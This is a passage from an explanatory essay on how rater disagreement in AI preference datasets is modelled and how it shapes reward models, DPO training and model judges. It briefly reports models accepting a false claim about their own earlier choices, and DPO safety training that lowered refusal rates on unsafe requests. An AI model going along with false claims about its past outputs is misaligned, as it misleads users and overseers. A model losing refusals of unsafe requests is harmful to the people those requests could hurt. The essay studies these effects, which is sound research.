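Replacing human reviewers with language models doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had earlier given reasons for its choice, but 52% of the time when it had given only the choice.

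Researchers can also track how raters read, without relying on what raters say about themselves. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset of preference judgments with records of which parts of the answers raters read and in what order. Raters tended to skip the later part of an answer, which makes it more plausible that some raters reject a 356-word answer without finishing it. Raters reread a section in 54% of trials, more often in the answer they chose than in the one they rejected.

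Going back to a section was associated with agreement between raters, while long or looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. These patterns could help identify careless judgments, since a rater who never reached a false claim can't have weighed it. They are less useful for interpreting careful judgments, because someone who loops between two answers may be confused, have no preference, or see that both are good.

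### A rater's tastes across many pairs

A mixed-effects model can show whether a rater's choices on many pairs follow a taste, such as a liking for short answers. Let $g_{ui}$ be how strongly rater $u$ leans towards answer A on pair $i$, so that she picks A when $g_{ui}$ is positive:

$$g_{ui} = q_i + p_u + t_u x_i + e_{ui}$$

- $q_i$, the item term, is how much better A is than B for the average rater.
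- $p_u$, the rater term, is a general lean towards A. If A is simply the answer on the left, this is a habit of clicking on the left.
- $t_u$ is the rater's taste for length, compared with the average rater's, and $x_i$ is how much longer A is than B.
- $e_{ui}$, the residual, is everything else, including slips.

The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which are the same for all raters, with random effects, which differ between raters. The random effects are usually assumed to follow a bell curve centred on zero. The main quantity of interest is the variance of $t_u$, which measures how much raters differ in their taste for length. If it is zero, any disagreement over long and short answers must have another cause.

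Suppose A is the long answer about necklaces, B is the short one, and four raters split two to two. The explanations for the split then predict different terms:

| Explanation | Item term | Taste for length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters made a mistake | clearly favours one answer | near zero | large for the two who slipped |
| People want different things | near zero | positive for two raters, negative for two | small |
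| The prompt left something out | near zero | near zero | large, but shrinks when raters know the facts |
| Nobody has a settled preference | near zero | near zero | large, and changes if raters judge the pair again |

The model is therefore most useful for testing whether people want different things. With only one set of choices, it can't tell the other three explanations apart, because the disagreement ends up in the residual under all of them. A developer would also need repeated judgments or added context to separate them. Unmeasured tastes end up in the residual too, for example when a rater likes warm answers and nobody has measured warmth.

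A rater's shortcut can also look like a preference. If a rater with no preference always picks the longer answer, the fitted model will show a preference for length. If she always picks the answer on the left, the effect appears in $p_u$, provided that the project randomizes the order of the two answers.

Random slips can look like a taste for short answers if most raters favour long ones. Suppose a rater disagrees with the majority on 20 pairs and picks the shorter answer on 17 of them. If the majority chose the longer answer on half of all pairs, random slips would produce 17 or more short picks only about 0.1% of the time. If the majority chose the longer answer on 65% of pairs, most slips would favour the shorter answer anyway, and the chance would rise to about 4%. At that rate, in a pool of 189 raters like MultiPref's, we'd expect about eight to show this pattern by chance if each had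 slipped on 20 pairs. One remedy is to multiply $q_i$ by a separate reliability for each rater, so that the model can represent a rater who ignores quality without giving her a taste for brevity.

The model also has to decide how far to trust a pattern based on few choices. It does this by pulling each rater's estimated taste towards the average. If the length gap is the same size on all $n$ pairs she judged, the model keeps the fraction

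$$\frac{n}{n + v_e / v_t}$$

of the raw estimate, where $v_e$ is the variance of the residual and $v_t$ is the variance of tastes across raters. If the residual varies four times as much as tastes do, the model keeps half of the estimate after four pairs and five sixths after twenty.

### Personal rankings and careless clicking

An early model of this kind is *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, by Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016). HodgeRank is a method for turning comparisons into one overall ranking, and the team added terms for individual raters. When rater $u$ compares items $i$ and $j$, the model for her choice is

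$$y_{uij} = (\theta_i + \delta_{ui}) - (\theta_j + \delta_{uj}) + \gamma_u + \varepsilon_{uij}$$

Here $\theta$ is an item's score shared by all raters, $\delta$ is the rater's personal departure from that score, $\gamma$ is the rater's tendency to click on one side, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method assumes that most raters follow the common ranking. It starts with no personal terms, adds them first for the raters who depart most clearly, and stops when the model best predicts held-out comparisons.

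The team tested it on real raters, but not on AI answers. The raters judged which of two faces was older, which of two images had better quality, and which of two universities they would rather attend. The errors below are averaged over held-out comparisons. They appear to be squared errors for choices coded as 1 and −1. If so, a model that always predicted an even split would have an error of 1.

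| Task | One common ranking | With rater terms |
|---|---|---|
| Age of faces | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Quality of images | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Appeal of universities | 0.822 | 0.720 |

These are reductions of 22%, 37% and 12%, but they don't all come from differences in taste. In the image data, nine of the ten raters whom the method first identified as having a personal ranking had clicked on the same side every time. The team found that the website selected the left button by default, so lazy raters could continue without choosing. So the largest improvement probably comes partly from modeling inattention.

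The faces have correct ages, so differences in how raters rank them by age aren't a matter of taste. One rater ranked the faces almost in reverse, which suggests that the rater misunderstood the task or sabotaged it. Another rater also departed from the majority, but correctly ranked a 51-year-old as older than a 46-year-old, a pair the common ranking had reversed. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority may therefore be wrong, or may be more accurate than the majority.

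Comparing universities is the closest of these tasks to a matter of taste, yet the version of the method that predicted best gave only seven of the 340 raters a personal ranking. Xu, Xiong and colleagues explain that some others seemed to depart strongly from the common ranking but had made too few comparisons to tell with confidence.

HodgeRank also has no term for a feature such as length. It learns a separate personal score for each item, which works for 30 faces that everybody compares. In chat data, almost every prompt comes with new answers. A model for that data needs features that recur across prompts, because a personal score for one necklace answer doesn't help predict a rater's choice on the next prompt.

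### Who is hard to predict

Patterns in a rater's behaviour may be easy to miss in a single judgment. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of VariErr's four raters had written a label and its explanation. They tested it on items it hadn't seen and tried to remove the effect of each item's content. Given one label and explanation, the classifier identified the right rater 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same rater, it was right 96% of the time.

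One rater also chose "neither" more often than the others, and another chose "contradicts" most often. But much of what the classifier recognised may be writing style, since one rater wrote longer explanations and another said "I" more often. Raters can differ in style without wanting different things from an assistant. With only four raters, the study shows that stable habits exist but not how much of the disagreement they cause.

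Chen and colleagues then trained language models to imitate each rater. They used the DPO loss, with the target rater's label and explanation as the chosen answer and another rater's as the rejected one. They state that the rejected answer is only less typical of the target rater, not wrong. They report that this improved the imitation beyond what ordinary training on the rater's own labels achieved.

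Recognising a rater is easier than predicting what she will choose. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) compared 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets of single texts rated for qualities such as politeness or hate speech. It measured how often each rater disagreed with the others and how large the methods' errors were on her held-out ratings.

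The methods made worse predictions for people who disagreed more. For a rater one standard deviation above the average in disagreement, the prediction error was higher by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). This is the squared error divided by the square of the scale's range, so on a scale with a range of 100 points, a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a method that predicts the average rating for everyone will do worst on people far from the average, and the study included such methods as baselines. But the result held when the team left out any one family of methods, so the baselines alone don't explain it. Rater-specific models seem to work best for people with common views, although people with unusual views are the main reason to build them.

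Raters who disagree a lot may be hard to predict because they are careless, or because they have consistent views that the methods fail to learn. More data from a rater should help in the second case, but Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many texts a person had rated and how well the methods predicted that person's ratings. This fits carelessness slightly better, but it could also mean that the methods make poor use of a person's history. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same rater supplied more ratings.

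For chat answers, the main result on real raters is that EpiPersona outperformed a single shared model on PRISM. That improvement is an average, so it could hide the pattern that Lowmanstone and colleagues found. A fairer test would report accuracy separately for raters who often disagree with the majority.

### Large datasets of individual preferences

A dataset needs many choices from the same person to estimate their tastes, and several people judging the same pair of answers to estimate disagreement. Anthropic's early data have neither in a usable form. PRISM identifies its raters but has only one rater per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by a Meta-led team (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), describes a larger dataset called Community Alignment.

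| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written reasons | no | mostly once per conversation | for 44% of comparisons |

If the residual variance is again four times the variance in tastes, a mixed-effects model would keep 83% of a typical PRISM rater's estimated taste and 94% of a typical Community Alignment rater's. The shared prompts matter even more, because when only one person judges a prompt, her choice of the short answer may reflect her taste or the quality of that answer, and only her choices on other prompts can help separate the two. MultiPref already had four raters per prompt, although Community Alignment calls itself the first preference dataset with several, but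 ten or more give a much better picture of how people divide.

DICES, a 2023 dataset by Aroyo and colleagues, also has several raters for each conversation. Xu and colleagues note that its wide range of raters makes it possible to study how judgments vary between demographic groups. But DICES records whether people consider a conversation safe, not which of two answers they prefer, and someone may find two answers equally safe and still strongly prefer one.

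Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. One was a model's default answer, and the other three varied along a dimension of values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning. The team scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

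This shows that people's choices vary widely within countries, but not yet that the variation reflects stable tastes. The two dimensions in the analysis covered 70% of the prompts, so a typical person answered about seven prompts on each. If people had picked at random among the three written answers, a quarter of them would still have averaged below 0.3 or above 0.7, and the scores would also have clustered around the middle. A better test would score each person separately on two halves of their prompts. If people who leaned towards tradition in one half also did so in the other, random picking couldn't explain the spread.

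The survey also found one reason ordinary preference data may understate differences between people. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. A rater might want an answer about loss to affirm her faith, but she can't express that preference if all four answers are secular. In the mixed-effects model, $x_i$ is then zero for religious content on every pair, so the data carry no information about that preference.

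Asking the model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and the team used this approach for Community Alignment. The greater variety makes raters' tastes easier to detect. It probably also makes raters disagree more often than they would when choosing between two ordinary answers, so the dataset's disagreement rates shouldn't be compared directly with MultiPref's.

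### Weak demographic effects and strong personal tastes

Developers sometimes check for real differences among raters by comparing groups, such as younger and older raters. Even if the groups choose almost alike, the remaining disagreement isn't necessarily noise.

Suppose half of all raters are young and half are old. Among the young, 55% always prefer short answers and 45% always prefer long ones, and among the old the percentages are reversed. Nobody ever makes a mistake or changes her mind. Personal taste then explains all of the variation in choices, but age explains only 1% of it, because the variance between the age groups is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the total variance is 0.25.

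In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) likewise stress that people with similar backgrounds can differ considerably. They recommend using demographic labels to define and check the population that a dataset covers, not to assume what a member of a group wants. A clear difference between groups is still useful evidence, since random slips don't depend on a rater's age. But the difference could also arise because one group reads less carefully or understands the instructions differently.

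A rater's past choices usually predict her next choice better than her age does. If raters in the example pick the kind of answer they prefer 90% of the time, a developer who knows only a rater's age can predict her next choice correctly 54% of the time. A developer who knows only her previous choice, and predicts that she will pick the same kind of answer again, will be right 82% of the time.

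## What each reading does to the trained model

Each explanation of a disputed pair suggests a different way to train on it. A developer who suspects rater error takes the majority label or drops the pair. One who thinks people want different things keeps every label or trains the model to adapt to its user. One who thinks the prompt was incomplete adds context or teaches the model to ask for it. One who thinks the raters had no settled preference leaves out their labels. The choice matters in practice only if these treatments produce noticeably different assistants. Researchers have compared some of them, mostly on small models.

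### Reward models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained Llama 3 8B reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority labels or every individual judgment, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley-Terry models gave to the answer they scored higher, so the minimum is 50%.

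| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a side | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Training on every judgment made the models less decisive, as expected when dissenting votes count, but it did so for both agreed preferences and ties.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models score disputed pairs much like agreed ones. The resemblance is only rough for one model, which they trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a side, by 0.86 when they mostly saw a tie, and by 1.22 on disputed pairs. On pairs with clear preferences on both sides, the difference was 1.34. So the difference was somewhat smaller on disputed pairs than on pairs where raters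 agreed on a side, but it was not smallest where people disagreed most strongly.

The team then checked whether a small score gap could reveal a disputed pair. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5. The Llama models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger reward models did no better on MultiPref, with 0.49 for Skywork (27 billion parameters) and 0.40 for Nemotron (70 billion).

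Values below 0.5 mean the disputed pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps. This may be partly because the other pairs included ties, which have the smallest gaps. A single score per answer can't separate ties from evenly split disputes, since the best gap is zero for both.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

To separate them, Zhang and colleagues built on the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The older version learns only which answer won. The new one also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer. It treats the difference between the two rewards as a bell curve:

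$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters who like one of two similar answers probably liking the other. During training, the team sets $\rho$ in proportion to the share of raters who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a clear preference for A. The corresponding negative cut-offs apply to B.

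Suppose both answers have the same mean and $\rho$ is zero. The model then predicts these shares of votes:

| Standard deviation of each answer | Clearly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Clearly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 8% | 84% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |

The training loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares $p_k$ are from the raters' actual shares $q_k$:

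$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If two raters clearly prefer the long answer about necklaces and two clearly prefer the short one, the loss is 0.52 with the large standard deviation and about 10.7 with the small one. If all four call it a tie, the loss is 1.96 with the large standard deviation and 0.17 with the small one. Training therefore raises the standard deviation for answers that divide raters and lowers it for answers that raters find equally good.

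The method flags a pair as disputed when the difference in means is small and the standard deviations are large. For HelpSteer2, the team also trained a classifier that predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. An answer counts as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
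| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Older mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training a Bradley-Terry model on majority labels gives nearly the same accuracy as training it on all labels, where accuracy means agreement with the individual raters' choices. With 500 test pairs, the small differences could easily be due to chance.

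The AUROC figures are reported to three decimals but are less precise than that. If strongly disputed pairs are as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, there are only about 55 of them for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2, which gives margins of error of about 0.08 and 0.07. The improvement over Bradley-Terry on MultiPref is probably real, but the ranking of the last three methods on HelpSteer2 is uncertain.

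An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for a good filter. If the method's scores for disputed and other pairs follow two equally wide bell curves, a threshold that flags a fifth of the other pairs would catch about a third of the disputed ones. If 11% of all pairs are disputed, only about 17% of the flagged pairs would be disputed, so removing the flagged pairs would mostly remove good data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such predictions when training a chat model, but leave that experiment to future work.

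### Judges that pick a winner

Language models that act as judges can also name a winner or call a tie, and their verdicts often decide which training method looks successful. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and counted how often it named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a side | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
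| Disputed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Clear preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a side just as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a side somewhat less often on disputed pairs, except where raters on both sides had clear preferences. Picking a side can be reasonable, since three of four raters may have preferred that answer. It becomes a problem if the judge keeps favouring one side of a dispute that reasonable people could settle either way.

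Some evidence supports this. On disputed MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said they couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. On a separate set of underspecified prompts, the judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify.

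Developers who think that missing context causes disagreement might train a model to ask who the necklace is for, and the judge would then rate the model as worse. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used their classifier to select the 50 most divisive prompts, of which 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. On six underspecified prompts, a model asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them.

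These comparisons don't include human votes on the same answers, so the judge's preferences may partly match those of most users. Many people probably find a clarifying question annoying when a useful answer was possible.

The reward models in these experiments date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures model judges separately against different pools of human raters. It concludes that the pools disagree a lot about individual items, although this doesn't show on small leaderboards. A judge can therefore look more or less accurate depending on which raters' answers are treated as correct.

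*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight model judges from three families on 1,248 decisions about whether a source was relevant and supported a claim. The judges' ranking changed on cases where they disagreed, and no single model reliably matched the label human reviewers had settled on. Citation checks usually have a right answer, so taste alone doesn't explain why judges are unreliable on contested cases.

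### What DPO does to an acceptable answer

DPO treats a rejected answer the same way whatever the reason for the rejection. If $d$ is the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, a training step pushes on the logarithms of their probabilities with forces of

$$+\beta\,(1-\sigma(d)) \quad\text{and}\quad -\beta\,(1-\sigma(d))$$

Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by the same amount, which depends only on how far the model already favours the chosen answer. A false answer and a good answer that narrowly lost are therefore pushed down equally if their score gaps are the same.

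The study by Chua and colleagues includes a question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for which 1957 and 1963 are equally defensible answers. If a dataset records 1957 as the winner, DPO makes 1963 less likely relative to it, just as it would a wrong date. The study also shows how much picking one winner can distort the apparent support for answers. Participants accepted the answers in position A 212 times and those in position C 193 times, but A was the single winner on 57 prompts and C on only 14. The method of breaking ties may account for part of this difference, because many prompts had no single leader.

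Keeping every vote prevents DPO from pushing when the raters split evenly. It protects a minority's answer much less than one might expect, because of the constant $\beta$. If DPO fits the votes exactly, it multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by

$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $P$ is A's share of the votes. With a $\beta$ of 1, a 75% majority triples the odds, so a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give them in proportion to the votes. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, even a 55% majority multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a 75% majority leaves B almost no chance. A developer can therefore keep all the minority's labels and still train a model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

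### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO only has to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%. If training raises the chosen answer to 12% and lowers the rejected one to 6%, the chosen answer is twice as likely. If training instead lowers them to 5% and 1%, the chosen answer is five times as likely, which gives a lower loss. But the two answers' combined probability has then fallen from 20% to 6%, and the other 14 percentage points have gone to other answers, which may be better or worse.

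In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest test, they trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

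Their explanation is that a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the vectors of the chosen and the rejected word. Apart from an amount that is the same for all other words, the log-probability of another word $z$ grows in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_+ - W_-)$$

Suppose for simplicity that the vectors have one dimension, which runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" then gives 0.5, which points towards "Yes". The two words share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share.

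For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score they call CHES. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen and the rejected answer. The score is

$$s_w \cdot s_l - s_w \cdot s_w$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The team sorted the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen answers generally fell further in probability in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, they became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

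In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. Raters who prefer short answers also produce such pairs, for instance by picking the short answer about necklaces. DPO may therefore have particular trouble learning from these raters, because it can make the answers they chose less likely as well as the ones they rejected.

The most serious result is that training meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as better than other answers, and trained each model on its own pairs. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and the researchers ranked them with a reward model. After training, Llama's refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

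Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, measured by a length-adjusted version of the score, prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that makes the model imitate the chosen answers also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

The quality of the rejected answer seems to matter less here than how much it differs from the chosen one. Training on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, but so did training on pairs with no refusals. This is a problem for datasets such as MultiPref, where raters often disagree about which of two refusals is better. DPO could make the model refuse less whichever refusal the majority vote picks.

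But nobody collected human votes in this experiment, so it doesn't show that disputed pairs cause more displacement than ones raters agree on. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, which suggests displacement is often harmless there.

### Five ways of handling the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of treatments in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for five qualities, including toxicity, on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and they gave different scores in 85% of cases.

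The team turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used each to train seven models with DPO. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The number of labels in the table follows from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Treatment | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
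| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority perspectives.

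The amount of data could explain much of this. The unanimous set has about a twentieth as many labels as the full one, so its weak result doesn't show that a model learns the wrong thing from unanimous labels. A fairer test would use the same number of labels from every set.

The comparison between averaging and majority voting avoids this problem, because both give one label per answer. But majority voting works badly on a five-point scale with three raters. If the raters give 1, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, so the method picks one at random, whereas the average rounds to 3. This probably explains why majority voting did barely better than keeping one rater's rating.

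When three raters choose between two answers, one answer always gets a majority, and rounding the average vote picks the same one. Averaging would therefore lose its advantage in an ordinary preference dataset without ties. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on majority labels are about as accurate as those trained on individual labels.

A model can also become less toxic without serving more kinds of people, and if lenient raters were the minority, ignoring them might reduce toxicity even further. The models hadn't had the usual safety training, so they had more room to improve than most developers' models would. On a standard test of general knowledge, training on unanimous ratings lowered one model's score by 5.5 points and raised another's by 1.3.

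A separate experiment compared models trained on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar, at 0.046. So the choice of raters changes the model, but these effects are small compared with the overall reduction in toxicity.

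GPT-4o-mini judged these models too. A lower score for emotional awareness may only mean that a group's idea of it differs from the judge's. Two experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether Black or conservative participants would. A better test would have each group rate the models trained on its own feedback and on the other group's.

### Treatments without a common test

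Ali and colleagues' experiment doesn't include a model that adapts to its user, and the other studies use different data and measures. Weighting raters by reliability changed benchmark scores by a few points, sometimes for the worse. Persona tailoring beat ordinary DPO at fitting a stated persona, but only the tailored model had trained with personas. The results can't be combined into a ranking because no treatment was tested on the same data in all of these studies.

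The proposal to exclude labels without a settled preference has even less support. Ali and colleagues came closest to testing it when they reduced the five-point scale to two points and dropped the neutral ratings. Toxicity then fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. But the two-point scale also removed the difference between strong and weak ratings, and a neutral rating of one answer isn't the same as having no preference between two.

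Any comparison would also need a suitable measure of success. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate different views: presenting a range of reasonable answers, adapting to a particular perspective on request, or giving different answers about as often as people in the population would. The paper argues that standard training may make models worse at the third.

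These goals can conflict. Suppose again that 70% of users want a practical reply and 30% want an empathetic one, and that the model gives one or the other.

| Model | All users who get what they want | Of the 70% | Of the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always practical | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Varies in proportion to the votes | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| Guesses what each user wants, correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |

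The second model reproduces the population's preferences exactly but satisfies fewer people than the first, because its answers don't depend on who is asking. The third does best overall here, but it would do worse than the first if fewer than 70% of its guesses were correct. That could easily happen, since current methods are least accurate for people with unusual views.

Xu and colleagues propose two measures that would show these differences. One compares the spread of a model's answers with the spread of human answers, and the second model would get a perfect score on it. The other, minority regret, measures how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model trained for that group. It would be 100 points for the first model, 70 for the second and 20 for the third. A toxicity score wouldn't distinguish the three models, since both replies are harmless.

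## Which lasting differences should count

Minority regret counts every unmet preference as a loss. A model would score as badly for ignoring people who want help forging documents as for ignoring people who want empathy. Repeated judgments are similarly limited, because they can show that a rater will choose the same answer again next month but not that a developer should train a model to give it.

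Suppose a prompt asks whether antibiotics help with a cold. One answer correctly says that they don't, because viruses cause colds, and the other says that they speed up recovery. If 18% of raters believe that antibiotics help and always pick the wrong answer, while everyone else always picks the right one, lasting disagreement ($\tau$) is 0.59, far above the threshold of 0.15 that Saravanan and colleagues used in their tests. Under their rule, the developer should personalize, which here means misinforming people who already hold a false belief.

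A rater can also apply the wrong criterion every time. If the task is to pick the more accurate answer and she always picks the friendlier one, we can learn a lot about her taste from her labels but little about which answer is more accurate. Other raters know the facts and understand the task, but want something that would hurt somebody else.

### Taste, value, fact and safety

Lasting disagreements can be about at least four kinds of things. The examples for value and safety use prompts from a dataset described in *CoVal*, a post by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026).

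| Type | Preference pair | What a lasting split means |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | A long or a short answer about gold and silver necklaces | Different answers suit different people, at no cost to anyone else |
| Value | An answer on whether universal basic income would help the US economy that takes a side, or one that sets out both | People want different things from an assistant, and no experiment would prove either side wrong |
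| Fact | An answer that says antibiotics help with a cold, or one that says they don't | One side is mistaken |
| Safety | Instructions for adopting a child from Guatemala with forged papers and bribes, or a refusal that suggests lawful routes | Some raters would accept a risk to a person outside the conversation |

Who should judge a difference depends on its type. Users know best how long they want an answer to be, but their preferences don't affect what antibiotics do. In the adoption case, the child bears much of the risk, so neither the user's preference nor a vote among raters can settle the matter.

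Many pairs mix these types. Someone who rejects a blunt correction about antibiotics may accept the fact but dislike the tone. People also disagree about which type a pair belongs to. The year of Malaysia's independence, for example, looks like a question of fact but has two defensible answers.

### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on what the developer asked raters to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between asking raters for their own view (descriptive instructions) and asking them to apply a written rule even if they disagree with it (prescriptive instructions).

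Suppose 20 raters judge the pair about basic income, and three prefer the answer that takes a side. If the raters were asked which answer they would rather receive, those three labels are evidence that some people want an assistant with opinions. If they were told to reject any answer that takes a side on a contested policy, the same three labels are errors. The developer should then retrain the raters if they misapplied the rule, or rewrite the rule if it was unclear.

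Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance as Cohen's does, but works for more than two raters. Raters agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, but a short definition made no clear difference. Raters given the definition also disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own opinion. So a developer who only tells raters to prefer the "more harmless" answer, and explains it in one sentence, is probably collecting opinions.

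High agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

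A developer who collects opinions has to decide whose to collect, and needs far more raters than preference datasets usually have. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Raters who are asked for their opinions may also still make mistakes, such as skimming an answer or getting a fact wrong.

Early preference datasets mixed the two approaches. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, so it probably excluded some of the people most likely to disagree.

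### A range from noise to signal

Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, think the right treatment of disagreement depends on the task. They place tasks on a range with three parts:

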